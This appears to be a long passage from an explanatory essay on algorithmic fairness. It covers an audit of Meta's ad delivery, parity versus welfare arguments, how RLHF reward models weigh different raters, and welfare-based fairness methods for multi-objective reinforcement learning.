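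Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of ads, using Meta's system for reducing discrimination on one ad in each pair. The system worked by its own measure, since racial disparity was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without it and below 10% with it. But ads run with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12% more. In four of six pairs for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw the ad less with the system.

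The settlement permits this because it limits only the disparity in views. As Imana and colleagues point out, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have perfect parity. They also tried dividing the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Their test advertisements cost only $20 each and were not for housing, although they labelled them as housing advertisements to switch the system on. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that Meta's design caused the losses and that reducing disparity didn't require them.

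*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that equalises error rates by adjusting cutoffs. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served subgroup. In *FairSelect* (2026), only a minority of fairness methods improved the fairness measures when used alone, and many had no effect or widened gaps between subgroups. But some combinations made results much fairer without making predictions worse.

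*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) turns the objection into a test that a method passes only if no group's error rises. Meeting such a standard can require a larger budget. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), on environmental policies, found that a policy with low disparity brought groups less benefit than one that maximised total welfare. A planner needed at least a 30% budget to keep disparity low while giving the low-poverty group as much as it got from the welfare-maximising policy on a 20% budget.

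### The case for parity

Discrimination law gives developers a reason to monitor error rates regardless of the effect on total welfare. A court may ask whether a lender could have met its goals with less inequality between groups, which requires measuring that inequality. But a legal reason to measure inequality doesn't make every way of removing it just. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, and how the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Everyone then had the same access to the pools, but closing them expressed contempt for the Black residents who had asked to be let in.

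Legal requirements can also conflict. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and a group fairness score generally use a separate cutoff for each group, which a court might consider discriminatory. In their test, a model with no access to group membership still approximated separate cutoffs.

Another defence appeals to equal standing, the idea behind Anderson's view of equality. If a hospital's system misses far more cancers in one group, patients in that group may reasonably conclude that the hospital cares less about them. Levelling down can sometimes express equal concern. During a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone. Nobody gained a licence, but gay and lesbian residents understood the measure as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold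 back a model until it works acceptably for every group. But this defence depends on the levelling down being a deliberate and temporary protest, so it doesn't cover software that lowers one group's results to satisfy a constraint.

The strongest reason to keep parity measures is that the alternative relies on the bank's own estimates of harm, which are hard to trust. Our bank's case against lending to middling applicants depends on its estimate that a default harms the borrower by 20 units. If the true figure is 5, such a loan benefits the borrower by 2.5 units on average, and "Raise B" is good for group B. A bank that would rather not lend to these people has a motive to exaggerate the harm. Selection rates are much harder to manipulate because an auditor can count approvals. Error rates offer less protection because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have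 repaid.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes weighting people's benefits as a social planner would, but somebody still has to choose the weights and estimate the benefits. Hu and Chen regard utility as only a partial guide. These problems are a good reason to publish selection and error rates for every group, but a weaker reason to train a system to equalise them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept these rates as a warning that something may be wrong. A bank that aims for equal selection rates still estimates benefits, because it treats every loan as worth the same to whoever receives it, including people who will default.

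## How does training on human ratings weigh different people?

Developers who train a chatbot on pooled human ratings give every label equal weight, whether the rater barely cared or had a great deal at stake. They may not have chosen a rule for weighing one rater against another, but the way they fit the reward model amounts to one.

### Two answers and a hundred raters

Suppose a chatbot can answer a common question in two ways. Of every 100 people who ask, 80 gain 1 unit of wellbeing from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 20 gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The same people rate the answers. Giving everyone A produces 80 units in total and giving everyone B produces 200, so a utilitarian would always give B.

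If each rater picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of the labels favour A. A reward model fits these labels by scoring A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. How often the trained chatbot gives A depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and the penalty weight is 1, the trained chatbot gives A 80% of the time, which matches the labels. As the developers reduce the penalty, A's share approaches 100%.

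Other rules can also mix the answers, if people ask often enough for their gains to average out. Maximin, which makes the lowest gain as large as possible, gives A 10 times out of 11. Each of the 80 then gains 1 unit 10 times out of 11, and each of the 20 gains 10 units one time in 11, so everyone gains 10/11 of a unit on average. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains, is highest when A is given 80% of the time, because 80 of its factors grow with A's share and 20 grow with B's. The size of the minority's gain doesn't change this, because it multiplies the product by the same amount whatever the shares are. If the product has one factor per group instead of one per person, it is highest when A's share is 50%.

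| Rule | Share of A | Gain for each of the 80 | Gain for each of the 20 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Pooled labels, matched | 80% | 0.8 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Pooled labels, optimised hard | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nash, one factor per person | 80% | 0.8 | 2 | 1.04 |
| Nash, one factor per group | 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Maximin | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

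A chatbot that follows maximin gives the minority's answer less often than one that matches the labels. Maximin raises the gain of whoever gains least, and the 20 gain so much from answer B that they need it only occasionally to keep up with everybody else. If they gained only 0.1 from B, the chatbot would give B 10 times out of 11, and the other 80 would lose most of what they could have had. A minority with a strong preference does best under the utilitarian rule, while one with a weak preference does better under maximin.

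### Votes in place of wellbeing

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater was. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

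Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With only two answers, this is majority rule. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, no method of fitting a reward model can reliably rank answers by average wellbeing, even with unlimited comparisons. In our example, the labels would be the same if the 20 gained 1.1 units from B instead of 10, even though A would then have the larger total.

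Pooling does no harm to the ranking when the differences between raters behave like random noise that is equally large for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. The Pell Grant case is different because one group cares far more than the other about one kind of answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a possible advantage in the Borda count, which tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

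Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tried it on a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the method cut this to 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the estimated range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking answers this way would come close to maximin if the disagreement were between people rather than between the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness.

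In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the standard method of fitting these models, and broad generalisations of it, fail basic axioms of social choice theory. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the failed axioms include Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's choices between pairs of answers if those choices form a consistent ranking. A model with few weights can misrank a pair that everyone agrees on because doing so improves its fit to many other pairs.

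Ge and colleagues design new rules with better guarantees, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than standard fitting does. These improvements are worth making, since a reward model that ignores unanimous agreement is clearly faulty. But they would not help the 20 people who need answer B, because pairwise majority consistency requires the model to rank A first when 80% of raters prefer it.

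### How much can pooled ratings lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether training on pooled ratings produces high average utility, leaving fairness aside. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 might therefore achieve only half the best possible average.

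In this model, raters sometimes pick the answer that is worse for them, and do so more often when the difference is small. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliable the raters are. The probability that a rater picks an answer worth d more to them than the alternative is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). To fit our example to this scale, we divide all the gains by ten, so the 80 gain 0.1 from A and the 20 gain 1 from B.

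| β | Each of the 80 picks A | Each of the 20 picks B | Labels favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 58.5% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The labels come closer to reflecting total wellbeing when raters are less reliable, because raters with weaker preferences make more mistakes. The 80 raters who prefer A do so only mildly, so they often pick B by accident. When β is 1, B wins a majority of the labels, and a chatbot optimised hard enough would give B, the answer with the larger total wellbeing.

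Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

at least when there are many possible answers. The bound is about 2.5 when β is 5, and 5.0 when β is 10. Their proof uses a case much like ours, in which a few people care a great deal about one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the others. The group sizes are chosen so that every comparison splits evenly, which leaves no way to tell which answer has the highest average. Our example nearly reaches the bound when β is 5: the labels split almost evenly, although B is worth 2.5 times as much as A on average.

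Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this bound, or about 25 when β is 10. With a penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare other answers with one popular answer. The reward model fits those comparisons closely and may misrank two less common answers. If the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, the penalty keeps training from making it much more likely, so the chatbot has to choose between the two misranked answers.

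A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the penalty. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mix of answers and try to get raters to prefer theirs, and it looks for a mix that no other mix would beat. Despite its name, it does not maximise Nash welfare. In our example with β at 10, answer A wins 58.5% of the comparisons, so without a penalty this method would always give A. The guarantee limits distortion in the worst case, but it gives the 20 no special protection.

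The exponential result may also be too pessimistic about RLHF in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can be, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Even a perfect utilitarian aligner could still give B every time and leave 80 people with nothing, because distortion measures only average utility.

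### Raters who exaggerate

If ratings work like votes, raters may have reason to vote strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 45% prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average, or Borda count, of 77.5%. B's count is 72.5%, so A wins. But if the 45% falsely rate C above A, A's count falls to 55% and B wins.

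Raters can benefit from exaggerating even when there are only two answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels reflect how strongly raters feel, as in the model with β, each rater can gain by acting as if they felt more strongly. Suppose β is 10 and the chatbot matches the labels. If everybody rates honestly, the chatbot gives A 58.5% of the time. On the original scale, each of the 80 then gains 0.58 and each of the 20 gains 4.15, for an average of 1.30. If the 80 start picking A every time, A's share rises to 80%. Each of the 80 then gains 0.8, but the gain for each of the 20 falls to 2 and the average falls to 1.04.

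When raters always pick the answer they prefer, their labels contain the least information about how much they care, but honest labels are also easiest to get because raters can't exaggerate further. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF gives nobody a reason to lie in this case, provided the chatbot chooses between each pair of answers in proportion to their labels. A false vote on A against C then affects only how the chatbot chooses between those two. In the Borda example, the chatbot instead picks the top answer out of three, so a false vote about C can change whether A or B wins.

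### A reward model for each group

One way to keep a minority's preferences from disappearing in the pool is to fit a separate reward model to each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels. Then they refit each model to its own raters, and repeat both steps until the groups settle. If r_u is the reward model for group u, they train the chatbot to maximise

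the lowest average of r_u across the groups − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β is now the weight of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility theorem. It compares what a group gets from a chatbot trained on one pooled reward model with what it would get from one trained for that group alone. The shortfall is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the ratings and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small and unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single chatbot, however, which cannot give every group its ideal when groups want different things. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages minorities, but it does not establish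 that maximin is the right way to distribute the shortfall.

The first experiment with MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model for both groups, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. Both groups could be satisfied at once here, unlike the people who want answers A and B.

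They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of the raters. As one group came to outnumber the other by 10 to 1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B.

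| Preference set | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1 | Second | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | First | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | First | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3 | Second | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The second group, the minority in the 10-to-1 mix, did 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three sets. Part of this difference comes from the data, because the paper describes the users behind the two reward models as evenly divided. With equal groups in both cases, the advantage shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. The test also used only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move a figure by 7 points. The first group lost nothing in any of these comparisons, which suggests that its preferences, like those about film reviews, were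 mostly compatible with the second group's. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pooled training can neglect a minority unnecessarily, but much weaker evidence about what happens when helping one group means harming another.

### Nash welfare among parties

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that developers know which party each label came from. A party can be an individual or a group, such as an organisation's customers. In their example, half the population values answers X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled labels split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model trained on them would not rank Y, the compromise, above X or Z. If developers learn each party's rewards separately, Y scores highest under both maximin and Nash welfare, because X and Z each leave one party with nothing.

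The utilitarian rule can't favor Y even with separate rewards, because each answer has the same total. A chatbot that gives X half the time and Z half the time would also give each party 0.5 on average. Preferring Y to this mixture requires the view, also found in the debate about risk, that a fair chance doesn't make up for an unfair result. Zhong and colleagues avoid the issue in this part of their work by considering only chatbots that always give the same answer to the same question.

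Their algorithm has two stages. It first estimates every party's reward together, on the assumption that the parties weigh the same few underlying qualities differently. This lets data from one party improve the estimates for the others. Next, it works out which rewards are plausible for each party given the limited data, and scores each candidate chatbot by the lowest Nash welfare that any plausible rewards would give. It picks the chatbot with the highest of these pessimistic scores. The resulting shortfall in Nash welfare is, with high probability, at most proportional to

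√[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of features that describe an answer and r the number of shared qualities. The bound can fail with probability δ. Four times as many comparisons halve it, and the middle term shrinks as more parties join. The same approach works for the utilitarian and maximin rules.

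Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not where zero lies on each party's scale. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a fixed constant to every reward to keep it positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different choice. In our example with answers A and B, adding 1 to everyone's gain lowers A's share under Nash welfare from 80% to 68%. Adding 10 lowers it to zero, which is the utilitarian choice. A developer who picks a large constant for technical convenience may therefore get a nearly utilitarian result while calling it Nash welfare.

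Zhong and colleagues also give every party equal weight and let others decide who the parties are. In our example, counting two groups instead of 100 people moved A's share from 80% to 50%. A group could therefore gain influence by registering as two parties. The analysis assumes honest raters, though they cite work showing that methods like theirs can reward dishonest ones.

### Floors under each rater's welfare

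Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method that lets developers maximise people's average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They describe each option by its features, which in data on kidney allocation include the years of life a patient would gain and the years they have waited. A system's "impact" is a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, weighted by how much that person cares about each feature. Average welfare and each person's welfare are therefore linear functions of the impact, so standard optimisation software can maximise the average while keeping everyone above the minimum.

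If people ask the same mix of questions in use as in training, pooled RLHF gives each person exactly the same average welfare as they would get if the system picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. For example, if 80% of raters choose A, a chatbot that matches the labels gives A 80% of the time. This is a kind of compromise, but it ignores how much each choice matters to people.

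Suppose the developers of our chatbot want to maximise the average gain but guarantee each of the 80 at least 0.2 units. The chatbot then gives A 20% of the time and B the rest, and the average gain falls from 2.0 to 1.76. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a minimum like this has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here each of the 80 has to count 2.5 times, so that their weighted total for A, 80 × 2.5, equals the minority's total of 200 for B. The minimum protects the majority, who would gain nothing under the utilitarian rule because it always chooses B.

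The height of the floor is a moral choice. One option is to guarantee that nobody is worse off than if the system chose at random. In our example, the chatbot must then give each answer exactly half the time, since any other mix is worse for one of the groups. Setting the floor as high as everyone can reach gives the maximin result. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" rule, under which people accept a loss if society gains enough. If the chatbot always gave B instead of splitting evenly, each of the 80 would lose half a unit, but the average would rise by 0.6. They would accept this if they gave the average a weight of at least 0.45 and put the remaining weight on their own gain.

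The researchers tested this on real preferences, using comparisons of language-model answers by 2,387 annotators. They estimated how much each annotator cared about 15 qualities of an answer. Under the utilitarian rule and under pooled RLHF, some annotators were worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The floors removed these losses, but higher floors lowered the average more. Most of that drop came from a small number of annotators whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. Without one of them, the system could move back towards the utilitarian optimum, and everyone else would benefit.

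Like a threshold rule, a floor takes absolute priority, however much the people above it lose. People may also exaggerate how badly a system serves them, since those at the floor get extra weight. Lower floors limit both problems, and a developer can plot the average against the height of the floor before choosing one.

Following a random rater gives raters no reason to lie, but it lowers average welfare. The loss was 26.0% of the best possible average on the language-model data, 15.7% on the kidney data and 41.8% on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. In theory the loss could be almost total, if a few people cared intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposed. That pattern did not generally arise in the data. In the kidney data, for instance, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed over how much they mattered.

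### Whose ratings to collect

Developers also weigh people when they decide whose ratings to pay for. Human labels are expensive, so some developers use a language model to predict how a person would label most comparisons and ask people about only a few. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a social welfare function to divide a limited budget for human labels. Each person's "utility" is the accuracy of the labels that represent them, and an isoelastic function gives priority to people with less accurate labels. Developers can also give extra weight to a chosen group.

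Ding and colleagues' algorithm buys one label at a time. It estimates how much error each possible label would remove, multiplies this by the person's weight, and gives more credit if that person's labels are currently poor. They tested it on synthetic preferences for fictional people from several regions, with a budget large enough to label 20% of the comparisons. For the African set, random spending raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, while the algorithm raised it to 90.4%. For the worst-served tenth, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 81.8% with random spending and to 87.5% with the algorithm.

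Most of this improvement came from finding the labels that the language model was likely to get wrong. Giving priority to the worst served added little. When the researchers moved from a simple average to a priority parameter of 6, accuracy for the worst-served tenth rose by less than 0.3 percentage points. A parameter of 6 is weaker than it looks because the formula adds 0.5 to everyone's accuracy before applying it. In the African set, someone typical of the worst-served tenth therefore started with only about 25% more weight than someone at the average. The initial gaps in accuracy were also fairly small.

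The choice of welfare function mattered even less after training. In two regions, trying four settings changed each measure of how well the chatbot predicted people's preferences by at most 0.13 points. Using the algorithm instead of spending the budget at random improved each measure by at least 0.37 points. A developer with a small budget should probably focus first on finding incorrect labels. A fairer welfare function may matter more when a language model predicts some people's preferences much worse than others'.

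### Is a preferred answer a benefit?

More accurate labels help developers learn what people prefer, but people don't always benefit from the answers they prefer, and often the rater isn't the person affected. In the kidney data, respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues use "welfare" to mean how well the system's decisions match the respondents' preferences, which leaves out the patients' wellbeing. A floor on welfare in this sense would ensure that no respondent finds the decisions too objectionable, but it would guarantee nothing to a patient who goes without a kidney.

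Labels about harm raise a similar problem. A rater who marks down an answer because it could help someone commit a crime is judging other people's safety. If developers treat the label as the rater's own gain, they count a moral opinion as wellbeing. A rater might also disapprove of an answer that greatly helps the person who asked. Someone has to decide whether the disapproval should count against the benefit, and they can't settle that by collecting a larger sample or fitting the reward model better.

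Even people who rate answers to their own questions can misjudge what is good for them. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant might find a paragraph about it distracting and prefer a shorter answer. MaxMin-RLHF could also overlook people who are satisfied with little, like Sen's cheerful disabled man, because their group would already have a high score.

For some questions, it makes sense to treat ratings as votes. If people disagree about how formal a public chatbot should be, giving each of them an equal say is reasonable, and training the chatbot to match their ratings roughly does that. Counting votes is a poor way to decide whether a chatbot should tell students about financial aid, because how many students like the answer matters less than what happens to those who need the aid. A developer could learn more about that by checking how many low-income students went on to apply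 for aid than by collecting another thousand ratings.

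## How can an agent that acts over time be made to share fairly?

Suppose a company trains a delivery agent to complete as many deliveries as possible. The total rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers increase the reward for delivering to those places, the agent starts to neglect others. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why adjusting a single reward may not produce a fair service.

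Their alternative is to give the agent a list of rewards after each action, with one entry for each person. Each person's rewards over a whole run add up to that person's return. If the developer then adds the returns together, the result is the same as if the agent had received a single summed reward after each action, and returns of 10 and 0 still beat returns of 4 and 4. To favour the more even result, the developer has to apply a rule such as maximin or Nash welfare to the returns.

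### One coin toss or ten turns

An agent has ten units to hand out, one at a time, to two users. It could toss a coin at the start and give all ten to the winner, or it could alternate between them.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected returns | Maximin of the expected returns | Expected maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

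The first score, the welfare of the expected return, averages before applying the rule, as in ex ante evaluation of a gamble, while the second, expected welfare, averages afterwards, as in ex post evaluation. The order makes no difference under the utilitarian rule, but under maximin it determines whether the two policies tie.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because the other score can rate a policy as fair when it is unfair on every run. It can even rank such a policy first, just as the ex ante rule ranked Carlie and Dave's gamble above a guaranteed 46 each.

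The gap between the scores also depends on what the developer counts as one run, so that choice is a decision about fairness. Suppose the agent tosses its coin every morning for 100 days. If each day is scored separately, expected maximin is zero. If the 100 days are scored as one run, it is about 460 units, the less lucky user's average total, compared with 500 from alternating.

### Why the agent may need a memory

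Reinforcement learning usually relies on a shortcut called the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward from the best next action plus the value of the situation that action leads to. The shortcut works because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them.

An agent that follows a rule favouring the worse off needs to know what each user has already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that has one unit left to give to one of two users. The unit should go to the second user if the totals so far are 10 and 2, but to the first if they are 2 and 10. Nothing else differs between the two cases, so an agent that sees only the present can't tell which action is right.

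The remedy is to show the agent everyone's running total and reward it after each action with the change in welfare. These changes add up to the welfare of the final totals minus a fixed starting value, so ordinary training methods work again.

How much memory helps depends on which score the developer uses. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one unit first goes to a random user, and the agent must then give one unit to every user but one. With ten users, an agent that remembers who got the first unit can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare, the product of the users' totals, is 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right person one time in ten. Otherwise somebody has nothing and the product is zero, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.1.

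But if that agent chooses at random which user to leave out, each user can expect 0.1 units from the first step and 0.9 from the second. The Nash welfare of the expected returns is then 1, as high as with memory. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) prove that there is always a policy without memory that achieves the highest welfare of expected returns. That policy may have to act at random, as in Diamond's example, where only a coin toss gives both people a chance of the indivisible good.

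An agent's plan can stop looking best to it partway through. Suppose the agent plans to give five units to the first user and then five to the second. If it reconsiders after giving out the first five and considers only the five that are left, it will split those equally, and the first user will end up with more.

Expected welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a series of items and decides who gets each one. Finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is then as hard as dividing indivisible goods. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case, even if nothing is random and the agent knows what everyone will gain.

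The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximise because a person's expected return depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Developers can search over those frequencies with standard optimisation methods. *FairDICE* (2025) uses the same frequencies to learn from stored data.

### Training with ranks and products

Siddique and colleagues' 2020 algorithms use a generalised Gini rule that gives each user half the weight of the next worse-off user. One type estimates each user's expected return and ranks the users from worst off to best off. It then calculates how a small change to the policy would affect each user and weights those effects by rank. When a different user becomes worst off during training, the largest weight moves to that user.

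They tested the algorithms on traffic lights at a junction of four roads, on a data centre that shares bandwidth among 16 computers, and on a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat. In each case, the new versions scored higher on the Gini rule than the ordinary ones and spread the results more evenly. In the wildlife simulation, ordinary training produced a higher combined population density, but a much less equal balance between the two species. Because the "users" here are species, a balanced score may suit conservationists without improving any animal's life.

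Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, is designed to maximize expected Nash welfare. For each action, it stores an estimate of what each user will receive afterwards. It adds these estimates to what the users already have and picks the action with the highest Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

In the first test, a simulated taxi served several routes. Agents using fixed weights never served all of them, whatever the weights, because they kept to the easy ones. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare, though a rotation that spent 227 steps on each route came close. In the second test, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. Rotation did worse here because it ignored nearby items that were not its current target. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent using fixed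 weights switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent collected much the same mix as before.

Learning took longer as the number of taxi routes grew. That is a serious limitation for a service with thousands of users, each of whom would need a separate entry in every list.

### Changing a trained agent

Developers may not know before training how much priority to give the worse off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network on many sets of rank weights, so that someone can choose among fair policies later.

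The inference-time method, published in August 2026, instead leaves a trained agent as it is. A second network gives each action a fairness score, which predicts how much the action will add to welfare given everyone's running totals. This network learns from records of the agent's behaviour with some random actions mixed in. When the agent is in use, the method multiplies the agent's probability of taking each action by e^(λ × fairness score), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A larger λ gives fairness more influence.

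Suppose the agent would go left 80% of the time and right 20%, but going right is fairer. The method standardises the fairness scores, so with two actions they are always −1 and +1. With λ at 1, the agent then goes right 65% of the time. It would do so whether going right was slightly or much fairer, which seems to be a flaw.

In the wildlife simulation, agents adjusted this way produced the most equal densities and kept competitive totals. The results were much weaker in a game where an agent harvests four crops and fairness means a balanced harvest. The table compares three standard training algorithms, each in its ordinary form, with the adjustment, and retrained on the Gini rule.

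| Algorithm | Total: ordinary | Total: adjusted | Total: retrained | Lowest crop: ordinary | Lowest crop: adjusted | Lowest crop: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 804 | 483 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 695 | 614 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 639 | 619 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted agents as fair and efficient. These agents reduced overall inequality but still gathered almost none of the crop they harvested least. Only one retrained agent harvested a substantial amount of every crop, and its total was 31% below that of the ordinary version. The adjusted agents also beat the ordinary ones on the total, which the ordinary ones had been trained to maximise. The ordinary agents must therefore have learned poorly, and some of the improvement may have come from correcting that.

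### Which score do the methods optimise?

The August 2026 paper argues that developers must maximise the welfare of expected returns, because maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness when the welfare function is non-linear. It does not answer Fan and colleagues' objection that the welfare of expected returns can favour a policy that leaves someone with nothing in every run.

Its own method also works towards expected welfare. Its second network is trained on changes in welfare, which add up over each run to the welfare of that run's final totals. Training then averages these sums over runs. One of the three 2020 algorithms does the same, as its designers acknowledge. Siddique, Li and Cao add to the confusion by listing Fan and colleagues' method as one that maximises the welfare of expected returns.

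Both the 2020 and the August 2026 experiments use the other score, averaging each user's returns over many runs before applying the Gini rule. An agent that gave everything to one user in half the runs and to the other user in the rest could therefore get a perfect score for equality. Also reporting the lowest return any user gets in each run would reveal this. For something people receive only once, such as a kidney, expected welfare is the safer objective, because someone who loses out in one run can't make up for it in the next.

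### Fair at the end or fair throughout?

Even when everyone ends up with the same total, some people may have waited much longer for their share. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan people in B get none for the first two months.

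Alamdari and colleagues therefore let developers choose when to check fairness and how to combine the results. If we count each month how many doses the country with fewer has, then average those counts, the first plan scores 15,000 and the second 25,000.

Keeping track of everything people have received can make it harder for an agent to learn. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) trained agents to share items among ten people, two of whom usually benefited more than the rest. At each step, the agents gave one item each to two people. Agents that saw everyone's full totals shared fairly in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory, because the growing totals made it harder to learn a stable policy.

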